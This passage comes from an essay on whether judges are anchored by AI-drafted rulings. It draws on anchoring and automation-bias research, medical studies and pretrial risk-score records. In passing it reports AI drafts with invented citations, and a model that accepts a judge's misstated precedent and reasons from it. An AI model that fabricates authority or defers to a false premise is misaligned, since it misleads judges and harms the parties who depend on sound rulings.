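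Psychologists have also found that people can trust machines too little. *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, named this tendency and reported five forecasting experiments. In some of them, participants had to predict how well business school applicants would do as students. Participants first saw forecasts made by a statistical algorithm, a person, both or neither, then chose whether the algorithm's or the person's later forecasts would determine their pay. Those who had seen the algorithm's forecasts were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the person. Dietvorst and colleagues attributed this to people losing confidence in the algorithm more quickly than in a human who made the same mistake.

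If this holds for judges, a judge who finds an invented citation in an AI draft might distrust the next ten drafts. The Indian law students who had come across fabrications reported something similar. But Dietvorst's participants could see the algorithm's mistakes because forecasts can eventually be checked against outcomes, and those who had not watched it perform were more willing to rely on it. A judge gets that kind of feedback about a fake case but almost never about a missed defense or an overly generous award. She could become very suspicious of citations and still accept the draft's framing.

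Forecasts are also bare numbers, while a draft contains reasons. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) describes a blinded study in which contract law professors preferred AI answers to common hypotheticals over fellow professors' answers in about 75 percent of comparisons. Their preference may well have been justified, since they rated the AI answers harmful only 3.5 percent of the time, against nearly 40 percent for one of the professors. Because the study hid who wrote each answer, it can't show how experts treat text they know a machine produced, but it does suggest that the writing itself gives an expert little reason for suspicion.

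A judge also knows which side wrote a brief and discounts it for that reason. An AI draft comes from neither side but can still be slanted toward one. When Rodriguez tested a tool on a voting-rights case, the output applied strict scrutiny, the demanding standard the plaintiffs wanted. Rodriguez had applied the same standard himself, but he suspected that the tool did so only because the plaintiffs had filed more briefs. A judge who read the same argument in the plaintiffs' brief would know to look for the defendants' answer.

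### Writing up a decision already made

Rodriguez defends his use of AI drafts by arguing that a draft can't make up a judge's mind if she has decided before it exists. In *Judging AI*, he had written that he did not use generative AI to draft orders that he filed, and warned that a judge might become "anchored" to its answer. By the time he spoke to Wu in 2026, he sometimes had AI write up a ruling after he had decided, in areas of law he knows well.

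Rodriguez's test shows why knowing the case matters. He had tried a case with about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. After publishing his findings on a Texas restriction on paid canvassing near mail-in ballots, he asked a tool running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model long since replaced by newer ones, for an opinion on the same question. Only two or three of the opinion's 12 pages were relevant, and some of the rest discussed parties no longer in the case. He could see this because he had presided over the trial. Current models would probably produce a much better draft, and a judge who knew the case less well would have more trouble finding its faults.

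He then tried a longer prompt and got ten pages that he called impressive. He had asked for examples of the confusion the law had caused and for factual conclusions "showing how" it had limited the plaintiffs' speech, but not for evidence that the law had done neither. This was reasonable for a judge who had heard the evidence and ruled, but the draft could not test his ruling. Judges who write their own reasons sometimes discover that the reasons don't hold up, and change the result. A model can write plausible reasons for almost any result, so a judge who delegates the writing may never discover the problem. Liu and Li had a similar worry about Shenzhen.

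It is also hard to say when a judge has decided. Dominguez Braswell (2026), a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, argues in *Invisible Judgments* that every ruling rests on dozens of "micro-judgments," such as which filing to read first and which facts deserve the most attention. By the time judges sit down to decide, she writes, "much of the deciding has already happened." Rodriguez gave Wu the example of a hypothetical age discrimination case in which he would upload all the evidence on a summary judgment motion and ask the AI to identify statements that appear discriminatory. Whether such a case goes to trial can depend on one remark in a deposition. If the tool misses that remark, the judge commits an omission error before there is any draft, so deciding before reading the draft doesn't help.

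Rodriguez uses AI drafts only in areas he knows well. This is a sensible safeguard, but he set the rule for himself, and a judge with a mixed docket saves the most time by using AI drafts in the areas she knows least.

### A second account of the case

Judges have biases even without AI, and some hope AI can help. Dominguez Braswell notes that research on federal magistrate judges found anchoring and framing effects in their decisions, and that knowing about bias in general doesn't seem to cure it. She would like an AI system to ask judges to frame the issue, then show their framing next to the parties'. If a judge's framing follows one brief almost word for word, the judge may have anchored on it. The system could also record which way the judge leans after a first reading and show the judge that record later. In Rodriguez's simpler version, the judge finishes a draft and then uses AI to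 question its accuracy.

In all of these uses, judges form their own view before reading the AI's account, so they can compare the two. If the judge in the tenant's case had settled on $5,000 and then read an analysis supporting $9,000, she would have to explain the gap to herself. She might find that she had overlooked a month of broken heating, or she might raise her figure without a good reason.

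Ho and Martin give an example of what a second look can find. In a 2010 dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer of the US Supreme Court included a 43-page appendix surveying federal offices whose heads are legally protected from removal without cause. Ho and Martin gave the same task to STARA, a Stanford tool for searching statutes. In under an hour it found 93 percent of the offices Breyer had listed and at least eight more that plausibly met his criteria. One of the added offices had a protection that the Supreme Court struck down about a decade later. But the results of a search with fairly clear criteria are much easier to check than an argument about who should win.

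Their other tests are less encouraging. They gave a model questions from a real oral argument, and when one question misstated a precedent, the model accepted the misstatement and reasoned from it. A model that accepts a judge's mistaken premise can't alert her to the mistake. They also had a model write questions for a judge to ask, and it gave each issue about as much space as the briefs had. Judges often use oral argument to probe what the parties avoided, and the AI's account may leave out the same things.

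Dominguez Braswell writes that today's tools mostly do the opposite of what she describes, because they give a polished answer with the framing and the choice of facts already built in. She considers this far more dangerous than hallucinations. She also accepts that a badly designed prompt for reflection could reinforce a judge's first instinct, and she wants designers to validate these features before anyone assumes that they work. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal AI, published her article through its research arm, but her criticism of current products hardly reads like marketing.

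### Parties, reasons and appeals

Even if the judge misses an error, someone else may find it, because a ruling gives reasons and the losing side has a strong motive to attack them. Rodriguez mentions damage to a judge's reputation and reversal on appeal as risks that judges can weigh for themselves when choosing how to use AI.

Ehrlich would have the parties respond to the AI's draft before the ruling is final. Division Two of California's Fourth Appellate District, in Riverside, already sends the parties a tentative opinion in every appeal, and they argue from it a month or two later. Ehrlich has heard the justices discuss "what the tentative says" as if none of them had helped write it, and he infers that a research attorney probably did. He imagines courts announcing that AI wrote the tentative opinion and asking the lawyers what it got wrong. He thinks AI is good at applying settled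 law to established facts but has no conscience, meaning the ability to recognize that a legally correct result is unacceptable. The lawyers would have to point out such results.

This is probably the best answer so far to the problem of omissions. The landlord's lawyer would see at once that the draft ignored his defense, so the judge wouldn't have to find the gap herself. But the judges would also read the AI's proposed result before argument. Nathan Hochman, the Los Angeles County district attorney, told the Los Angeles Times that even a clerk's tentative ruling "greatly influences" a judge who has not yet taken a position. A Los Angeles judge outside the pilot said that an AI's tentative decision would become "your reference point" even for a judge who didn't adopt it. Both are describing anchoring, though neither offered data. Ehrlich himself fears that good AI analysis could turn the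 judge's review into a rubber stamp.

His proposal also depends on disclosure, which Los Angeles does not require for most AI drafts. Under the court's policy, a judge must disclose AI use only if AI wrote the entire document, so the rule does not cover a draft she has edited. The losing party may then not know there is an AI draft to question.

The check works best for people with lawyers. Attorneys found the errors in the orders that Neals and Wingate withdrew. A tenant without a lawyer would have to know what the correct ruling was, and Klapper himself expects ChatGPT to bring more people to court without lawyers. The most worrying use would be on petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets prisoners challenge convictions they believe were tainted by racial bias. The Los Angeles court says it has not begun this use, but a judge who attended a court presentation told CalMatters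 that the tool could draft tentative decisions to deny these petitions or move them forward. Because the process provides for appointing a lawyer once a petition shows merit, a lawyer might never see a petition wrongly denied at the first stage.

Appeals correct some errors, but most rulings never reach an appeals court. Many orders can't be appealed until the case ends, and most civil cases settle first. In the tenant's case, an appeal would cost the landlord more than the $3,000 he overpaid. He would probably lose it anyway, because appeals courts defer to trial judges on facts and amounts. Los Angeles courts are also short of court reporters, so many proceedings have no transcript, which makes appeals harder.

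Appeals courts may come to use the same tools. The Michigan Supreme Court has used Learned Hand's software since 2025 to review applications for permission to appeal. If a trial judge and the court reviewing her ruling both start from the same models, the reviewing court may miss what she missed.

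## Whether professional expertise protects against the two biases

Defenders of AI drafts expect a judge's training to keep her from following a draft too closely, while critics expect her to follow it much as anyone else would. Researchers have tested whether expertise protects against anchoring by giving sitting judges the same case with and without an irrelevant number. Most of the evidence on automation bias in experts comes from medicine, where doctors have worked with computer advice for decades.

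### Judges and a frivolous motion

Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001), in *Inside the Judicial Mind*, gave written problems to 167 federal magistrate judges in the United States. In one problem, a truck with faulty brakes had hit a man and left him unable to use his legs. According to the researchers' description, quoted by the blogger Buck (2008), one group of judges read the facts and said how much they would award in compensatory damages. The other group also learned that the defendant had asked the court to dismiss the case because it fell short of $75,000, the minimum for a "diversity" case, which a federal court can hear because the parties come from different states. These judges ruled on the motion and then said what they would award if they denied it.

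A man who has lost the use of his legs obviously has a claim worth more than $75,000, and the researchers later called the motion arguing otherwise frivolous on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog. Judges who never saw the motion awarded an average of $1,249,000, while those who had to rule on it awarded an average of $882,000, or 29 percent less. The Law Project's *The Anchoring Bias and its Effect on Judges* reports the same reduction.

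A judge who denied this motion had just concluded that $75,000 was far too low, yet the figure still seems to have lowered her award. Courts ask something similar of a judge with an AI draft, who is expected to recognize when a proposed figure is wrong and replace it with her own.

The same judges were somewhat less susceptible than laypeople to framing, where the wording of a choice changes the answer. They also did better on the inverse fallacy, which confuses the chance of seeing the evidence if someone is guilty with the chance that he is guilty given the evidence. Guthrie and colleagues reported no such advantage for anchoring. Training in weighing evidence may well help with problems that have a recognizable logical structure, but judges have no correct method for setting a damages award.

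In later work, Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie tested more than 600 trial judges in three countries and again found that anchors moved both damages and sentences. Some anchors in this line of research were numbers that no judge would defend using, such as the amount awarded in a similar case on a television court show, or a figure from evidence that the judges were legally required to disregard.

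### Sentences and dice

In Germany, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) used even more obviously meaningless anchors in *Playing dice with criminal sentences*. They asked legal professionals to sentence a defendant after hearing a sentencing demand. In the first study, the demand came from an irrelevant source. In the second, participants knew it had been picked at random, and in the third, they determined it themselves by throwing a pair of dice.

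Englich and colleagues found across their studies that expertise and experience did not reduce anchoring. In one study, 52 participants threw dice loaded to total either 3 or 9 and treated the total as the prosecutor's demand, in months, for a shoplifter. Each participant said whether the right sentence was higher or lower, and then gave a sentence. Those who threw a 9 gave 7.81 months on average, and those who threw a 3 gave 5.28.

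The size of the pull is easier to judge as an anchoring index, which divides the gap between the two groups' answers by the gap between their anchors:

anchoring index = (average after high anchor − average after low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

The anchoring index for the dice is (7.81 − 5.28) ÷ (9 − 3) = 0.42. An index of 0 would mean that the dice made no difference, and an index of 1 that each extra point on the dice added a month to the sentence. Daniel Kahneman made the experiment famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), where he gave the index as 50 percent because he used averages rounded to eight and five months. The index for the wheel of fortune in his own experiment with Tversky was (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10) = 0.36. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but there is no sign here that lawyers sentencing a shoplifter were harder to influence than people guessing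 how many African countries were in the United Nations.

The index is also an estimate of w, the draft's weight in the formula for the tenant's award. Because the anchors are assigned at random, the two groups' own figures should be about the same on average. They therefore cancel in the subtraction, which leaves w times the gap between the anchors.

When there is a group that saw no anchor, as in the truck case, its average stands in for the judges' own figure:

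w = ($1,249,000 − $882,000) ÷ ($1,249,000 − $75,000) = 0.31

In the tenant's case, the judge gave the draft a weight of 0.75, which raised the award from $5,000 to $8,000. The award would have been $6,240 with the magistrate judges' weight of 0.31 and $6,680 with the German lawyers' 0.42. At either of these lower weights, the judge's own assessment still counts for more than the draft, but the draft adds more than $1,000 to the award.

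Both weights are rough, because a few very large awards can shift average damages a lot and people may not actually combine numbers in this way. The weights could also be too low for AI drafts. The judges knew that the $75,000 came from a meritless motion and the lawyers had seen the dice, but the figure in an AI draft appears to come from a careful reading of the file.

### What all the experiments show together

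Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (2021), combined 29 studies with 8,549 participants, of whom 2,177 were legal professionals. They measured the effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. The effect was 0.58 when one group saw an anchor and the other saw none. If answers followed a bell curve, this would mean that about 72 percent of people who saw a high anchor gave a higher answer than the average person who saw none. The effect was 0.91 when one group saw a high anchor and the other a low one, as expected if the two anchors pulled answers in opposite directions.

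Before running the analysis, Bystranowski and colleagues predicted that legal professionals would anchor less than laypeople because they practice ignoring irrelevant information, are trained in deliberate reasoning, and know other cases that supply better anchors. They describe their results as preliminary evidence that legal expertise may change the size of the anchoring effect.

The finding supports only a limited conclusion because few experiments have compared lawyers and laypeople directly. The comparison is mostly between separate studies that used different cases and anchors. The professional group also includes 244 law students, whom Bystranowski and colleagues counted as professionals because there were too few to analyze separately.

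Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich contributed nine comparisons between judges who saw an anchor and judges who did not, with effect sizes (d) from 0.14 to 0.95. Their unweighted average is 0.53, a little below the 0.58 for all the studies together, so experience on the bench seems to protect judges only slightly, if at all.

The strongest evidence that expertise protects against anchoring comes from international arbitrators, who decide large commercial disputes. In one experiment by Franck and colleagues, three anchors produced effects of only 0.16 to 0.18, too small to distinguish from zero with about a hundred people in each comparison. But another of their experiments produced a d of 1.75, one of the largest in the collection. Arbitrators can apparently resist one anchor and follow another, so any general claim about expert immunity is hard to defend.

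The pooled figures are probably too high. Bystranowski and colleagues found some evidence of publication bias, which arises when studies with clear effects are more likely to be published. This bias seems unlikely to explain the whole effect, though, because *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a much larger analysis of 2,601 effect sizes from all fields, found extensive publication bias and still estimated a large effect after accounting for it.

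The larger analysis also found that anchors have little or no effect when people merely come across a number in passing. The strong effects come from experiments in which people explicitly compare the number with their own estimate. Bystranowski and colleagues had pointed out that if explicit comparison strengthens anchoring, legal decision-makers may anchor more in settings that require them to evaluate the anchor. A judge who must decide whether the award in an AI draft is right is in that setting, so requiring her to examine the figure closely won't necessarily prevent it from anchoring her.

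These experiments may overstate how strongly anchoring affects judges. Most use a short written summary, in which a single number stands out far more than it would in a real file with hundreds of pages, two sets of lawyers and a dozen competing figures. Bystranowski and colleagues expected such summaries to exaggerate the effect. In a real case, a judge can also look up what other courts awarded for the same injury. An AI draft may remove some of this protection, however, because it condenses the file to a few pages with one figure at the end, which is close to the format that psychologists chose to make anchoring easy to see.

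Evidence from real courtrooms is consistent with the experiments. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) list archival studies that found signs of anchoring in actual cases. They also describe research suggesting that judges use fewer considerations than they say they do. In a 1975 study by Ebbe Ebbesen and Vladimir Konecni, judges said they set bail by weighing the charges, the defendant's record, his job and his local ties, but their decisions followed the prosecutor's recommendation almost exclusively. In American trademark cases, federal courts recite tests of up to thirteen factors for whether consumers would confuse two brands, but Barton Beebe found that two of the factors seemed to decide the outcome.

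Simplifying like this isn't necessarily a failing, since an experienced judge may know which two factors matter. But the bail study suggests that a recommendation from a familiar source can replace the other factors while the judge believes she is still weighing them all.

### Doctors and wrong advice

Medical studies can measure automation bias because a biopsy or a careful count often establishes the right answer afterward. Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt reviewed the early research in *Automation bias* (2012). One of their measures was the negative consultation, in which a doctor changes a correct judgment after seeing wrong advice from a computer. This happened in 6 to 11 percent of consultations across several medical specialties.

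The studies behind that range appeared between 1999 and 2006 and tested the decision-support software of the time, which was very different from a language model. The range is therefore weak evidence of how often a doctor would follow today's systems, but the studies do show that trained professionals sometimes abandon correct answers for a machine's wrong ones.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested whether more experience reduces automation bias. They asked 27 radiologists to rate on the standard scale how suspicious each mammogram looked, and showed them ratings that supposedly came from an AI system but that the researchers had chosen. The first ten of these ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, twelve were wrong.

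| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least experienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*Average shares from Dratsch and colleagues.*

The most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to reject a wrong suggestion and give the correct rating. They were still wrong more than half the time when the supposed AI was wrong, although they did well when it was right. Only five of the 27 radiologists were in this group, so their exact error rate is uncertain. No real AI was involved, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to a category labeled "AI".

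Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested the same group of experts for both automation bias and anchoring. They asked 28 pathology professionals, more than half of them with over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images of tissue. The participants first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with estimates from an AI system that recognizes cells in images, which is also not a language model. To simulate a busy laboratory, the researchers put a ten-second countdown on half of the images in each round.

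Without the countdown, the AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. Rosbach and colleagues also counted negative consultations, in which an expert gave up a correct answer for a wrong one after seeing the AI's. For this they used the 25 percent threshold that a sample must reach for a common kind of genetic test. In 560 assisted estimates, the experts switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times. They were right to switch in 29 cases and wrong in the other 38, or 7 percent of all the estimates.

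That 7 percent can't be compared directly with the mammography results because the two rates have different denominators. Dratsch and colleagues counted errors among the cases where the suggestion was wrong. The pathology figure is a share of all 560 estimates, including the many where the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong alone. The rate among cases where an expert could have made this mistake must be higher. On the other hand, the experts never repeated the task without the AI. Someone who estimates 26 percent one day may well estimate 24 percent two weeks later without help, so a few of the 38 may have been ordinary inconsistency.

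Negative consultations were equally frequent with and without time pressure, with 19 in each condition. But time pressure seems to have made them worse, because the experts' wrong estimates in these cases were off by an average of 28 percentage points under the countdown and 19 points without it. With so few cases, the researchers offered this only as a description. Such an effect would matter in courts, which usually adopt AI drafts because judges have too little time.

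Rosbach and colleagues measured anchoring by estimating how much weight experts' final answers gave to their own first estimates and how much to the AI's. The weights were 0.55 for the expert's estimate and 0.44 for the AI's. With the countdown, they were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48. These are the same kind of weight as w in the tenant's case, and 0.44 is slightly more than the weight the German lawyers gave the dice.

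But these experts were not necessarily making a mistake. Any weight on a dice roll is an error because the roll contains no information about the shoplifter, whereas an AI's cell count is informative. Giving about equal weight to two independent estimates of similar quality is usually sensible. Some of the 0.44 may not reflect influence, since a second look would tend to bring a pathologist closer to the truth, and therefore closer to an accurate AI. Rosbach and colleagues separately examined cases where the AI's estimate was worse than the expert's own. They found that the pull toward the AI was weaker but still present, and that remaining pull is the part that should be called bias.

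More experienced experts relied on the AI less. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its answer), experts with more than 15 years in the field were estimated to score about 0.18 lower than equally confident experts with fewer than five. Experts who felt confident while working alone relied on the AI slightly less, but those who felt confident while working with it relied on it more, and people were generally more confident with the AI than without it. A judge who feels more certain after reading a draft that agrees with her should probably not treat that feeling as evidence that she has reviewed the draft well.

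The closest medical study to a judge's situation is a randomized trial in which some doctors got wrong advice from a language model. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) asked 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in AI, to diagnose six written cases. All the doctors could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, but for half of them the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Doctors with the clean recommendations scored about 85 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed ones about 73 percent. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

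These doctors knew about AI's faults, could use other sources and did not have to open the recommendations. Their training did not prevent the harm, although it may have reduced it; the trial had no untrained group for comparison. It also had no group without AI, so some of the 14-point gap may reflect the help the first group got from correct advice on all six cases, rather than harm to the second group. The trial therefore shows that the quality of the text affected the doctors' conclusions, but not how many of them would have been right alone.

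### Teams of people and AI

Experiments that plant errors are designed to find harm, but a court would also want to know what happens in ordinary use. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments from many fields that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People working with AI did considerably better than people working alone, with an effect of 0.64 on a scale similar to Cohen's d. However, the combination did 0.23 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

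The two results are consistent if people use AI advice but cannot reliably tell when it is better than their own judgment. They benefit when it corrects their mistakes, but they also reject some good advice and accept some bad advice. This failure of appropriate reliance can include both algorithm aversion and automation bias.

Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people working with AI tended to outperform both people alone and the AI alone when people were better than the AI at the task. When the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the result worse than the AI's own. A plausible reason is that people who are good at a task also have a better sense of when to trust a second opinion. If so, expertise protects people mainly by helping them choose between their own answer and the AI's, even if it does little to prevent the AI's answer from influencing theirs.

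For a judge, this favors AI drafts in areas she knows well, the limit Rodriguez set for himself. It is less helpful on a mixed docket, and may become even less helpful as models improve and she outperforms them in fewer areas. No one can easily check which situation a given court is in, because rulings don't show whether the judge or the software would have done better.

The results also depended on the type of task. The combinations showed losses in tasks that involved choosing between options and gains in tasks that involved creating something, such as text. Deciding who wins a case means choosing between options, while writing the ruling means creating text, so the results suggest that a court should expect more from AI in the writing than in the deciding. However, most of the experiments involved decisions, and the researchers included only studies up to the middle of 2023, so few of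 those studies can have used models nearly as capable as the ones courts now use.

### From a number to an argument

Nearly all of these studies vary one item in the material an expert sees. In the studies of judges it is a number, and in the older medical studies and the mammography experiment it is a diagnosis or a category. An AI draft, by contrast, contains several pages of argument leading to a result. Bystranowski and colleagues excluded two studies from their analysis because they varied a whole expert opinion instead of a single figure. That was reasonable for an analysis of numerical anchors, but the best summary of anchoring in law therefore omits the experiments whose material most resembles an AI draft.

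Whether the results carry over depends partly on why anchoring happens, which psychologists dispute. According to the selective accessibility model, people who consider whether an anchor might be right think of facts that support it, and those facts then come to mind most easily when they form their own view. According to scale distortion theory, the anchor doesn't change people's beliefs, only how they translate them into numbers. For example, a draft award of $9,000 wouldn't change a judge's view that a tenant suffered a moderate inconvenience, but it would change how much money the judge thought a moderate inconvenience was worth. Bystranowski and colleagues conclude that the evidence favors neither theory.

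If scale distortion fully explains anchoring, an AI draft would affect awards and sentences but not the judge's view of who should win. If selective accessibility is right, the draft could also affect her view of the merits. A draft that rules for the tenant would bring the broken heating to mind more easily than the landlord's explanation. Englich and colleagues found some evidence for selective accessibility in a fourth study. Arguments against the defendant came to mind more readily for participants who had seen a high sentencing demand than for those who had seen a low one. Since a bare number had this effect, a worked-out argument might have a stronger one.

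A written argument also gives an expert reasoning to check. A judge can't find an error in a dice roll, but she is trained to notice when a draft relies on an overruled case or skips the question the parties argued about. The radiologists and pathologists had no such reasoning to check, because they mostly looked at an image and compared their impression with the machine's. It is quite possible that judges resist bad arguments well even if they resist irrelevant numbers poorly. The ChatGPT trial is a reason for doubt, because the doctors read text in their own field and still did worse when it was wrong. However, each of their cases had a correct diagnosis, while a judge's case often has no single correct answer.

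That last difference makes the research hard to repeat in court. The European Union's AI law requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing them to remain aware of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that it will often be difficult or impossible to prove that the bias occurred, because no one knows what the unbiased decision would have been. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed research on criminal risk scores partly because rearrests and missed court dates provide a benchmark, while none exists for the correctness of an opinion. They saw no sign of over-reliance in that research, but their review left out software that generates documents.

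A frivolous motion should not affect damages, so any effect is a mistake, but an argument in a draft is supposed to influence the judge. When a judge changes her mind after reading a draft, she may have been anchored, or the draft may have pointed out something she had missed, and her award would look the same either way. To distinguish the two, researchers could give judges sound and unsound drafts of the same ruling and see whether the unsound ones influenced them less. In the pathology study, bad estimates influenced the experts less than good ones did, but still had some effect.

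## Whether judges follow algorithmic recommendations

Kentucky has used algorithms to assess defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges' decisions about bail*. Risk scores provide the longest record of judges receiving machine advice. Unlike the experiments with dice and planted errors, this record comes from real decisions to jail or release people. It partly contradicts the fear that judges accept whatever a machine proposes, because judges often depart from the scores, and in two states the scores' influence shrank over time. But the effect of a Kentucky law shows that a recommendation can strongly influence judges, at least at first.

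### How a score reaches a judge

After an arrest in Kentucky, a court employee interviewed the defendant and added up points for the answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether he had missed a court date before or had another case pending. From March 2011 to mid-2013, 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Within 24 hours, the employee called a judge, described the arrest and could give the risk level, but not the points. The judge then took a few minutes to decide whether the defendant had to post money to leave jail.

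A risk level is a prediction, and the same prediction can support different recommendations. In June 2011, a Kentucky law added a recommendation that judges require no money bail from defendants at low or moderate risk. Judges could override it by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk."

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) calculated that about 90 percent of cases scored low or moderate, while judges had been releasing without money bail only 32 percent of defendants before the law. To match judges' existing practice, the legislature would have had to recommend release only for scores below 4 instead of below 14. An override rate therefore depends partly on how far the people who write the recommendation want to move judges, and a high rate doesn't necessarily mean judges distrust the score.

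The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which more than 40 American counties have used, assesses defendants by age and eight items of criminal history. It gives the judge a six-point score for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violence. A separate framework turns these into a recommendation that the judge can accept, modify or ignore.

These tools compute simple sums, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that most risk scores in use rest on older statistical methods instead of machine learning. They cite a review of six pretrial tools that scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a common measure of accuracy. This measure is the chance that a tool gives a higher risk score to a random defendant who went on to miss court or reoffend than to a random one who did not, so a coin toss would score 0.5. A judge who never overrode such a tool would often be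 wrong, so an override is not in itself a sign of algorithm aversion.

### Kentucky's recommendation

Albright, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, studied about 131,000 initial bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. After the law took effect, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants whom judges released without money bail rose 15 percentage points from a baseline of 31 percent. The share did not rise similarly among high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation.

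Judges followed the law's advice not to require money in about 46 percent of cases, so by this measure they look resistant. But without the law they would have required money in about 69 of every 100 such cases, and the law changed their decision in 15 of those 69, or 22 percent. The 22 percent figure is a more useful measure of whether machine advice influences judges, because a judge who agrees with a recommendation may have intended to do the same thing anyway.

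The 2011 law also required judges to consider the risk level, which they had previously been free to ignore, so some of the change could have come from the score rather than the recommendation. To separate the two effects, Albright compared defendants on either side of the boundary between 13 and 14 points, who were almost equally risky, though only those below it got the recommendation. Before the law, judges were already 6.5 percentage points more likely to release defendants just below the boundary without money bail, probably because they heard "moderate" instead of "high" and because fewer of these defendants had a felony record. After the law, the gap was 12.7 percentage points. The 6.2-point difference is the estimated effect of the recommendation, an increase of about 40 percent relative to the 16 percent release rate just above the boundary.

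Some judges might not have heard risk levels before the law, which would make the 6.2-point estimate too high. Albright checked this at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The gap there was 9.9 points after the law and about 2 points smaller before it, so she inferred that judges had already used the labels in roughly 80 percent of cases. Allowing for the other 20 percent, she put the effect of the recommendation at 30 to 40 percent for defendants near the boundary. She also looked at people arrested for misdemeanors who had no risk factors. Judges learn nothing new about them from a "low risk" label, but the share they released without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points after the law.

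The effect faded. Megan Stevenson, a law professor, studied the same law in 2018 and found a 13-point rise in releases without bail in the first months, according to The Intercept (2020). More than half of that rise had disappeared by early 2016, and Stevenson told The Intercept that "judges were going back to their prior ways." Albright's data end in mid-2013, so the two studies are compatible. Neither study shows whether the Kentucky judges over-relied on the recommendation, because a changed decision may have been a better one.

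### Virginia's sentencing score

In Virginia the score comes later, at sentencing, and is used to recommend alternatives to prison or jail for low-risk people convicted of drug, fraud and larceny offenses. In a policy brief on both states, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) wrote that the effects of such tools "depend crucially on how judges use them." Their later paper on Virginia, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), found that judges changed their sentences in response to the score but also departed from the recommendations in systematic ways. Adopting the tool did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration.

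Judges responded to the score, but the incarceration rate did not change. Doleac (2019), in a talk on an early version of the research, reported that scoring just above the low-risk cutoff made incarceration 6 to 7 percentage points more likely. Judges could have created this gap by becoming more lenient below the cutoff, harsher above it, or both. If they did both, the score would have changed who went to prison without changing how many people did.

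According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race helped predict when a judge would depart from the advice. The first three were associated with more lenient sentences, while Black defendants received longer ones. Stevenson and Doleac also found that the recommendations' influence declined over time, as it had in Kentucky.

A later study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions attributes more influence to the score. Yi-Jen Ho, a management scholar at Tulane, found that its recommendations made low-risk offenders more likely to avoid incarceration, by 16 percent for drug crimes, 11 percent for fraud and 6 percent for larceny. Jail terms fell by almost a month on average. These figures, from Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, concern people for whom the tool recommended an alternative to incarceration.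 Stevenson and Doleac studied the overall effect of adopting the tool, which is one reason the findings can differ.

Ho also compared reoffending rates among people for whom the tool recommended an alternative to incarceration. The rate was about 14 percent when the judge agreed and 25.71 percent when the judge incarcerated the person anyway. He concludes that following the tool reduces reoffending. But judges may have correctly identified and incarcerated riskier people based on factors the tool didn't count. Incarceration may also have made people more likely to reoffend. Two raw percentages can't distinguish these explanations, and only some of them would make overriding the tool a mistake.

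Judges also declined the tool's lenient advice more often for Black defendants. As a result, Black defendants were 6 percent less likely than similar white defendants to get an alternative to incarceration, and their jail terms were about a month longer.

### The randomized trial in Dane County

In both states, researchers had to infer what judges would have done without the tool, but Kosuke Imai and colleagues observed it directly in a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes the trial, in which judges received the PSA in some cases and not in others. A court employee numbered cases in the order they came in, which made the assignment effectively random. At a hearing soon after arrest, the judge chose between a signature bond, which requires no deposit, and cash bail. Assignment ran for 30 months between 2017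 and 2019.

The trial covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the PSA followed its recommendation 70 percent of the time, but they were no better or worse than judges without it at telling who would reoffend. *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms* (Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues, 2025) quotes the researchers' conclusion that the PSA had "little impact" on the judge's decision or the defendant's later behavior.

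Seventy percent agreement doesn't show that judges deferred to the PSA, because a judge who never sees it will often agree with it too, since she also looks at the defendant's record. Only the difference between decisions made with the PSA and decisions made without it measures its influence, and on average that difference was small. If the cases were split evenly and the outcomes occurred in about 30 percent of them, the margin of error for the difference was about four percentage points. The study could therefore easily have missed an effect of two or three points, though an effect as large as Kentucky's 15 points would have been obvious.

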